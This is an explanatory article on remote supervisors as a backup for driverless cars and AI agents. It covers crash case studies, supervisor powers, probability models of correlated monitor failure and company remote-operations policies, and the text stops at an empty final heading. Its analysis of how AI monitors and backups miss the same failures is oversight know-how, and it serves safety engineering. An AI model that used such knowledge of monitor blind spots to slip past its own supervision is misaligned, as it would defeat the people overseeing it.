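# Remote supervisors as redundancy for autonomous systems

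## What a remote supervisor is and when it adds redundancy

A remote supervisor is a person or AI system that can directly influence an autonomous system's actions from outside it. An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car, a drone or a software agent, that chooses and carries out its own actions for long stretches without a person directing each one. Remote supervisors do much routine work, like helping a car past a blocked street, but their main value for safety is redundancy, meaning a second way to do a safety task that can work when the first has failed.

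A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018 shows why an autonomous system might need a remote supervisor. Uber was testing a Volvo with its own experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when a car travelling at 45 mph would still be more than 100 metres away. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and by the time it registered an imminent collision, the situation was beyond what its braking system could handle. Uber's design ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator to step in,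 but the operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

That car was under joint control, meaning that automation and a person on the spot shared control. When both failed at once, only someone outside the car could still have acted, and their chances of stopping it in time would have depended heavily on what they were watching. A supervisor watching the road would have had less than six seconds to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car was not slowing and stop it. But the NTSB found that the phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip, so a supervisor watching live video from the car's inward-facing camera might have had minutes to act.

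The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when automation works well for a long time. So the automation itself helped make the operator a poor backup. Engineers worry even more about common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables both the main system and its backup. For example, mud on a car's cameras can blind both the driving software and the remote operator who sees through them.

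When an autonomous system cannot continue, it should enter a safe state. For road vehicles, this is usually called a "minimal risk condition", which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under proposed UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the vehicle is expected to stop fully with the parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder or drive to the nearest parking spot, and some of these options are much more dangerous than others. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the condition does not guarantee minimal risk, despite its name.

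### The supervisor's powers

A remote supervisor can be a person or another AI system. For example, a company might run a fleet of driverless cars while staff in a remote centre can see through the cars' cameras. Or an AI agent might pay a firm's invoices by reading each bill, checking it against the firm's orders and instructing the bank, while a second AI system watches the payments. The safe state is a stop somewhere out of harm's way for a car and an unsent payment for the invoice agent, which may annoy a supplier but loses no money. In either case, the supervisor could have any of five powers, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

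| Power | Driverless car | Invoice agent | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches the video and can only alert others | Reads the payment log | The system carries on |
| Advise | Suggests a way round an obstacle | Attaches a warning to a bill | The system carries on, or waits if it has asked for help |
| Approve | Confirms a manoeuvre before it starts | Releases each payment | The system waits |
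| Stop | Orders the car into its safe state | Freezes the payment | The system carries on |
| Drive | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Makes the payments itself | The task halts, or automation must take it back |

Someone who can only observe and raise alerts is not a remote supervisor, since someone else has to act on the alert. The last column also complicates the ranking, because a stop button works only if the supervisor notices a problem and presses it, whereas a system that needs approval stays put if the supervisor falls asleep. Approval is therefore the safer power wherever waiting is harmless. It is much less useful for a car already moving at speed, which cannot wait for permission each time it needs to brake.

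Official vocabularies divide these powers differently. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote operator gives in response to an event, but excludes immediate safety-critical intervention. Its definition of remote driving covers steering, braking and accelerating from beyond line of sight, and monitoring the road in readiness for such an intervention. The engineering body SAE's older definition of remote driving, which FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) reproduces, centres on performing the driving task in real time and gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automation.

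EU law has a role in between. Its "remote intervention operator" may activate or deactivate the driving system, ask it to begin a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is at a standstill. After such a stop, the operator may also have the car move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h, but may never drive it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the rules but left this definition unchanged. Someone who watched the road continuously, ready to press a stop button, could hold the EU role but apparently be a remote driver under BSI's wording. The terminology is still unsettled, and the proposed UN text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ. A person's job title is therefore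 a worse guide to whether a backup exists than what that person can make the vehicle do.

### Loops, control and oversight

Much writing on the subject places people "in the loop" or "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides and acts. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, tried to define these phrases by studying US rules for weapons and road vehicles. They begin with direct control, which a person exerts while the system runs. Someone in the loop has continuous physical control, as an ordinary driver does. Someone on the loop lets the system act but can override it, usually as a last resort. Remote control can be either, depending on the equipment.

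Their other category is indirect control, or control by design. Here people shape the system's behaviour beforehand, by verifying and testing it until they can predict and rely on what it does, and perhaps by giving it ethical rules for unavoidable accidents.

Even within Firlej and Taeihagh's article, the meaning of "in the loop" shifts a little. In their discussion of weapons, it describes machines that can select targets and use force only on a human command, which is closer to approving than to driving. They use "on the loop" more consistently, and it describes a remote supervisor acting as a backup. They call this kind of override an insurance policy, but it depends on the system's design. It needs a working link, a picture of what is happening and software that carries out the command, all of which developers have to build in advance. A design flaw can therefore disable the direct control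 meant to compensate for such flaws.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead distinguish control from oversight by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during a system's activity and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to prevent future ones. For example, a second AI system that holds a suspicious payment before it is sent is exercising control, while an auditor who reviews last month's invoices is doing oversight.

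The boundary is less clear when someone monitors a running system and steps in, which Manheim and Homewood call active oversight. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. An alert prevents nothing if the person who receives it can't stop the system. They are also sceptical of humans whose whole job is to approve what a computer has already decided, since a system can include such a person as a formality, with no real room for their judgement. That weakens the case for approval made above. A supervisor who approves every payment unread is worse than one who is asleep, because a payment that nobody approves is not sent.

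### Three conditions for redundancy

Chemical plants have long had to decide which safeguards count as backups. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its harmful end, and that neither the initiating event nor any other protection layer can impair. In *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, Dowell offers the memory aid "Detect, Decide, Deflect" and adds that a layer must be fast and strong enough to prevent the consequence.

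Carried over to remote supervision, this gives three conditions. A remote supervisor adds redundancy against a particular failure if it can detect the failure, can act on it in time to prevent the harm, and does not depend on whatever has failed. The word "particular" is important. The same supervisor may be an excellent backup for one failure and worthless for another, so a claim that a system "has remote backup" says little until someone names the failure. (How much risk a partly reliable backup removes is a matter for calculation.)

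A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 met some of the conditions better than others. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. According to Koopman's reconstruction, remote staff were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. They could see that she had been on the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the car was already moving. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, because its software had reacted to a spinning wheel.

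The staff did well at detection and were faster than the car. They also had some useful independence from the car. They relied on its cameras and on it having detected a collision, but not on the software that misclassified the collision. They would have lost this advantage if the cameras had failed. Even with a stop button, though, they would have had only about four seconds to understand the scene and press it, and part of the dragging would already have happened.

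Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote centre before it moved again. That requirement would have replaced the staff's power to stop the car with a power to approve its movement. They would not have had to react in time, because the car would have stayed still while they looked. It would not have prevented the first impact, against which the remote centre offered no redundancy.

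Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same difficulty with an imaginary weapon whose operator has only a very short time to veto an attack. They ask whether a human really controls such a weapon. The veto adds redundancy only if an operator can realistically use it before the weapon fires. The time available also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Manheim and Homewood note that banks sometimes discover fraud after a transfer and still reverse it. A supervisor of the invoice agent may therefore have hours to act, rather than the seconds a car's supervisor has, as long as the bank can still recover the money.

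### A helper who waits to be asked

Many remote centres for driverless cars provide help on request. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), an industry group, describes a vehicle that requests guidance from a remote person when it meets one of a set of "triggers", which are conditions it was not designed to handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor its cars. They answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice.

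Such a helper can meet the first condition only for failures that the system recognises. If a car stops at a flooded underpass and reports that it cannot find a path, the staff learn of the problem at once and have time to look, and they may see that the car should stay where it is. If the car's software mistakes the water for dry road, it sends no request, and nobody in the remote centre has any reason to open that car's video. The Tempe car is an example of the second case, because its software did not identify a problem until the collision was imminent. If a system can reject advice, it may also reject a correction for the same reason that it misjudged the scene.

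When a system recognises a failure, it can often handle it tolerably by entering its safe state, so help on request may do more to get cars moving again than to prevent crashes. Such help also matters for safety, because a car that recognises its problem and stops across a tram line or in front of a fire engine is still dangerous. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven US operators in 2026, describes remote assistance workers as important to safe operation and wants far stricter safeguards where no safety driver is on board. Waymo's arrangement is compatible with both that view and the company's insistence that its staff are not drivers. But under this arrangement, protection against errors the car doesn't notice must come from elsewhere, such as independent sensors and braking on the car.

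The invoice agent can have the same gap. If it consults the second AI system only when a bill looks odd, a forged bill that looks normal is paid without a second check. Sending every payment to the second system closes that gap, but if that system reads only the agent's summary, such as "known supplier, amount matches order", it inherits the agent's mistake. It would also need the original bill and the supplier's bank details from the firm's own records. Even then, two AI systems with similar training might both accept the same forgery, which would be a common-cause failure in which no component had broken.

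## Calculating how much a remote supervisor reduces risk

A remote supervisor prevents some accidents, misses others and occasionally causes one by stepping in when nothing is wrong. A calculation with assumed numbers shows how these effects combine and which matter most.

### The rescue chain

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars makes a million trips, and on 100 of them the software fails in a way that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. A remote supervisor can prevent a crash only if the connection works, they notice the problem, they then judge correctly what to do, and their command takes effect in time.

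Say that the connection works in 98% of failures. When it works, the supervisor notices 95% of the problems. When they notice, they choose the right action 90% of the time, and that action takes effect in time in 80% of cases. The chance of a rescue is the product of the four:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67

So the supervisor prevents 67 of the 100 crashes and 33 still happen, although none of the four steps looks especially weak.

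Each number is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that the car has failed and every earlier step has succeeded. A phone company might truthfully promise a connection 98% of the time, but if the cars tend to fail in storms, and storms also weaken the signal, the chance of a connection when a car has failed is lower. A citywide power cut, like San Francisco's in December 2025, can lower several of these probabilities at once.

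The product also shows where an improvement would help most. A perfect connection would reduce the number of crashes only from 33 to 32. If the command reached the car in time in 90% of cases rather than 80%, the number would fall to 25.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 failures have a cause that also disables the supervisor, such as mud on the cameras. All 10 end in crashes. The supervisor rescues 67% of the other 90, which leaves about 30 crashes, for a total of about 40. This calculation is correct only if the 67% describes failures that don't also disable the supervisor. If a company measured its rescue rate across all 100 failures, that rate already includes the muddy cameras, and adding them separately would count them twice.

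Finally, the supervisor can cause crashes by intervening by mistake. The software does not fail dangerously on 999,900 of the million trips. If the supervisor needlessly stops the car on one in every 1,000 of those trips, and one in 200 of those stops causes a crash, these false interventions add about 5 crashes.

| What the calculation includes | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| No remote supervisor | 100 |
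| A supervisor who rescues 67% of failures | 33 |
| The same, with a shared cause behind 10 of the 100 failures | 40 |
| The same, plus crashes from false interventions | 45 |

This supervisor is clearly worth having, but that depends on how bad the software is. If the software failed on only 10 trips per million, the same supervisor would prevent 6 crashes and still cause 5. With better software than that, they would soon do more harm than good, unless they also made fewer false interventions. (Crashes also differ in severity. A needless stop may lead to a dented bumper and a missed failure to a death, so a fuller calculation would multiply each count by its cost.)

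### Shared causes and correlated errors

The 10% assumed above for shared causes matters more than it may seem. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains the arithmetic that makes redundancy attractive to engineers. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely. Manufacturers can use this multiplication to claim reliability that they could never demonstrate in a laboratory.

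Downer gives several cases in which the proviso was false. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown into volcanic ash. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its backup, which ran the same software, both shut down over a number too large for them to handle.

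The beta-factor model is a simple way to correct the multiplication. It divides a component's failures into a fraction β (beta), whose causes also disable its twin, and a remainder that strikes each component independently. If each component fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With Downer's 1 in 10,000 for q and 10% for β, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in 100 million, so joint failure is about 1,000 times as likely as simple multiplication would give. Nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes, so making each component more reliable against its own faults would hardly change the total. The fleet calculation above applies the same idea to two dissimilar partners, where even a supervisor who never made a mistake would not prevent the 10 crashes that have a shared cause.

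β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, and a value that engineers obtained from pairs of pumps is weak evidence about software paired with a person watching video. The model also assumes that a shared cause either makes both the car and the supervisor fail or affects neither. But fog, for example, may make a pedestrian harder for both to see without blinding either.

A second formula can deal with fog. Suppose that two monitors, components that judge another system's behaviour, examine the same dangerous cases. The first has a miss rate of a, meaning that it fails to act in that share of cases, and the second has a miss rate of b. The chance that both miss is

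ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated and positive if the monitors tend to miss the same cases. If each monitor misses 10% of cases and ρ is 0.3, 3.7% of cases are missed by both, compared with 1% if the misses were unrelated. Once the first monitor has missed a case, the second has a 37% chance of missing it too.

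The correlation ρ can be misleading when one monitor is much better than the other. If the first misses 1 case in 10,000 and the second misses 1 in 3, ρ cannot exceed about 0.014, and at that value the second monitor misses every case that the first one misses. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore mean the backup is useless, so it is safer to ask directly how often the second monitor misses the cases that the first one missed.

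Two systems can have correlated errors even if they share no parts. The standard explanation is that some cases are intrinsically harder than others (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, drawing on earlier models). Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that each of two monitors misses 1% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each kind of case. Each monitor then misses 5.9% of all cases. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would miss 0.35% of them. They actually both miss 2.5%, about seven times as many, because their misses are concentrated in the hard cases.

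### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to avoid this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and computers run all the versions at once and take the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

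Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the output with that of a program they trusted.

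Six of the versions never failed, and on average a version failed in about 0.07% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same subtle mistakes. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

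Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its programmers had followed a casual, classroom process, the tests were inadequate, and the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA study with six versions, in which researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

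Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first results. They noted that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also argued that UCLA had counted the wrong thing. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so only a count of simultaneous failures can test independence, and the UCLA study had not published one. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, made that count and also rejected independence.

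This convincingly answers the charge that sloppy work produced the result. The small scale is a fairer complaint, and Knight and Leveson accept that every university experiment had limits of this kind. They also claimed less than their critics suggested. They never said that redundancy was useless, and in their own data it helped considerably. A single version failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed only about once, an improvement of more than 600 times instead of roughly 17.

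*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. If their failures had been independent, about 115 such cases would have been expected. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, and programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on the same inputs.

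Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting is much less effective against a mistake that most versions share, and the proportion with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. Buying the supervisor's AI model from a different company therefore does not guarantee independence, and the overlap between two particular models has to be measured.

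Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. Two good systems fail together so rarely that measuring the rate would take too long to be practical.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

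Littlewood and Rushby propose a way around this difficulty that grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

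Littlewood and Rushby propose that assessors estimate the probability that the simple backup system contains any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They call a backup with no such faults "perfect". They also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Both systems can therefore fail together only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.

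If the main system fails on a given case with probability pA, and the backup contains a fault with probability pB, the chance that both fail on that case is at most pA × pB. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault does not change from case to case. If both probabilities are already known, the main system's failure on a hard case gives no further information about whether the backup is faulty. If both systems were complex, difficult cases would make their failures correlated, and the formula would have to include that correlation.

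Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for doubts that concern both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what they are supposed to do. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In their example, the main system fails in 1 case in 1,000, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000. The two therefore fail together in at most about 2 cases per 100,000. A complex backup might instead miss 1 case in 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between its misses and the main system's. The two would then fail together in about 32 cases per 100,000, 16 times the bound for the simple backup.

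The smaller number depends partly on belief about the backup, which limits how far anyone can rely on it. In the example, there is a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and a 1% chance that it may be worthless, and the bound averages over the two. If a company installed the same monitor in 10,000 cars, that 1% chance would apply to all the cars together, and if the monitor were faulty, every car would have the same fault.

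The probability of imperfection is also hard to estimate, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience of doing so. They suggest that the evidence could include failure-free testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A single failure in testing would show that the program is imperfect.

Assessors may also be unable to estimate the two probabilities independently. If the main system does badly in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the task and trust the backup less as well. Littlewood and Rushby include such doubts in C, which then limits how low the combined estimate can be. Even if pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, making their product 1 in 100 million, a C of 1 in 100,000 would dominate the result. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by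 Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, treats this dependence between beliefs as a remaining problem.

The most serious limitation is that a monitor can meet its specification perfectly when the specification itself is wrong. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers considered that rate physically implausible, so the monitor was designed to treat it as a sign of a faulty electronic data connection, and the resulting reset blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the aircraft really was rolling that fast and that the monitor worked exactly as specified.

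This was a false intervention, a risk they analyze separately. For a monitor that would otherwise add little danger, the chance of being imperfect at detecting failures might only need to be as low as 1 in 1,000. If false alarms are harmful, they suggest that the chance of being imperfect at avoiding them might need to be around one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

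Neither a person nor a large AI model could plausibly be perfect, so the argument does not apply directly to most remote supervisors. But it supports adding a small, fixed rule alongside them. For the invoice agent, the rule could block any payment to a bank account missing from the firm's list of suppliers. An engineer might well prove that the rule always does this. It would not stop an inflated bill from a genuine supplier, and it would fail if a fraudster had altered the list, so the firm would still need a supervisor who could understand the bill.

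### When another safeguard makes things worse

All of these calculations assume that adding a supervisor does not change the rest of the system. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed that assumption after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could reduce security, because each addition brings new ways to fail, people try less hard when they think others will do the job, and organisations that feel safer take more risks.

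The first is familiar from engineering. In 1966, part of the core of Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, melted because a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the coolant (Touran 2022). The builders had added the zirconium late in construction as a safety upgrade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. In Sagan's equivalent, any new guard might be working for the attackers. A remote supervisor brings a similar risk, because a connection that lets them stop a car could also let an intruder stop it, or let one mistaken command stop the whole fleet.

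Sagan illustrated the second reason with a simple model in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each further guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) examined this model in a commentary, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, and tried a gentler assumption, in which each further guard multiplies every guard's chance by 0.85. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

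| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. In Bunn's, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn finds the second pattern more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but stresses that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. He adds that the effect could even be reversed, since guards who expect to lose may run away, while guards with enough colleagues may stand and fight.

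Other responses were mixed. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force on a computer and found support for two of the three mechanisms. New ways to fail could make the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the first problem. Extra risk-taking did not make it backfire. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so Sagan's argument is best read as a warning to check for these effects rather than as evidence that they are large.

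The rescue-chain numbers show how much worse a driver would have to get to cancel the benefit of a remote supervisor. Suppose a safety driver misses 10% of dangerous failures, and the company adds a remote supervisor who rescues 67% of those, which should leave about 3%. If the driver relaxes because someone else is watching and starts missing 30%, the two together miss about 10%, which is no better than the driver alone did before. A threefold rise is large, but the Tempe operator's phone use shows how far a driver's attention can slip. Bunn recommended using security exercises to measure how guards' performance changes with the size of the force. A car company could similarly record how often its drivers look away from the road before and after they learn that they have remote backup.

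## Deciding what the supervisor may do: advise, approve, stop or drive

Many companies design their cars to reject some remote commands, a possibility the rescue chain left out. A remote supervisor can therefore spot a danger, send the right command in time and still fail to prevent the harm. Giving the supervisor more authority solves that problem but makes the supervisor's mistakes more dangerous.

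### What seven companies allow

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies what their remote staff could make a vehicle do. The trucking company Aurora replied in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its staff could only give information or advice. Tesla replied that its staff could drive the car as a last resort. The other five companies' answers fell between these two.

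| Company | What remote staff can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise a truck that requests help | The truck follows advice only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | The car overrides input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The car decides whether and how to follow |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | The vehicle can reject, adjust or delay it |
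| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another, or occasionally direct the car to move or stop | The car makes a manoeuvre only if it judges it safe |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can prompt a stopped car forward | The car can reject advice; prompted movement is at 2 mph with fixed steering angles |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems, or drive it | Staff can take over only at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph |

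These are the companies' own descriptions. May Mobility and Waymo treated their detailed operating limits as confidential, so the list may be incomplete.

Some of what the companies call guidance is closer to approval. When a Motional car meets confusing traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the remote centre a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again before moving.

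Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move the short distance out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla goes much further by letting its staff take direct control once they have tried everything else, if the car's software grants them access. In its letter, Tesla calls this "a redundancy measure" that can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. That description is fair for a car that has stopped and cannot continue, but the power is useless when a car is driving normally towards a hazard. Under Tesla's rules, a remote operator could not have taken control of the Uber car in Tempe, which was travelling at about 45 mph.

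None of the seven letters describes a way for remote staff to stop a moving vehicle by overriding its software. Motional comes closest. Its agents may direct a car to stop, for example near an emergency scene, but the software remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre. Motional also told Markey that it does not use remote assistance as a failsafe. Most of these staff therefore assist the software but do not back it up, so the backup must come from equipment on the vehicle, such as the redundant sensors and computers that Waymo says its cars carry.

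### Who has the last word

If a car's software can reject a remote supervisor's advice, it can protect people from the supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor cannot reliably correct the software when it is wrong.

Waymo gave Markey an example of remote advice working well. A remote agent suggested a route, but the car, which had better information than the agent, delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

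Suppose the supervisor sees a cyclist whom the software has missed and advises the car to wait. Because the software shows a clear path, the car may drive on anyway, so the advice can fail in exactly the cases where a supervisor is needed.

A company can soften this dilemma by deciding separately who has the last word on moving and who has it on stopping. The four powers divide these decisions differently:

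- **Advise.** The software decides both. This catches problems that the software recognises but cannot solve. It leaves the software's unrecognised mistakes in place.
- **Approve.** The supervisor can keep the car still. If the software can also refuse to move after receiving approval, as at May Mobility and Motional, the car moves only when both agree. This catches a wrong decision to move by either one, but creates extra waiting.
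- **Stop.** The supervisor can halt a moving car but cannot make it go. This catches errors that the software does not recognise, provided that someone is watching, and creates needless or badly placed stops.
- **Drive.** The supervisor decides both, except where the company keeps some protection active, such as automatic braking. This can free a car whose software has no usable plan, and it creates the possibility that the supervisor will crash it.

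Suppose a company lets a car move only if the software and the supervisor agree that it should. In difficult situations, assume each favours moving in 1% of the cases where the car should stay put, and staying put in 5% of the cases where it should go. If their errors are independent, the car will move in only 1 in 10,000 of the cases where it should stay put, but it will stay put in almost 10% of the cases where it should go.

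That trade-off is good for the invoice agent or a car waiting in a quiet street, but bad for a truck stopped in a live motorway lane.

Requiring approval would often be worth the delay just after a collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car braked to a halt in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to the sequence that Koopman wanted after the Cruise crash, in which the car moved off with a woman trapped underneath.

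According to Waymo's letter, its software is designed to pull over after it detects a collision, with or without confirmation from a remote operator. The software may have good ways to check first that nobody is under the car, but the design still lets it make the final decision when a mistake could be terrible and a short wait would usually do little harm.

### When remote staff drive

Letting a remote supervisor drive can lead to crashes. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, based on Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

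In July 2025 a car in Austin, Texas, would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third crash, in which an operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. In August one operator touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and another hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

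Lambert emphasises that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is almost guaranteed, because a takeover that goes well does not lead to a crash report. Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of takeovers end in a crash.

The cases are more useful as evidence about the kind of work remote drivers do. They take over when the software is stuck, so they often start in a tight or confusing place that they did not drive into. They can hit things that an on-site driver might have seen or felt.

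Tesla's speed cap limits the damage a crash can do. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 10 mph it has about a fifteenth of the energy it would have at 39 mph, the speed of the Uber car when it hit the pedestrian in Tempe. The August crashes and the one in Houston caused only property damage. But a remote driver who failed to see a small child could still do serious harm at 10 mph, so a clear view of the car's surroundings remains just as important.

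### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street had no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

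The Waymo car sent its remote centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's own side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody was hit.

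The software had started with the right action, but the remote agent's answer reversed it. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The question's wording may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, and did not state that the car would drive past if the answer was "No". Motional's practice of sending the agent a proposed plan might reduce this kind of error, since an agent who misreads a detail might still object to a plan to "pass the school bus".

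#### Could the car have refused?

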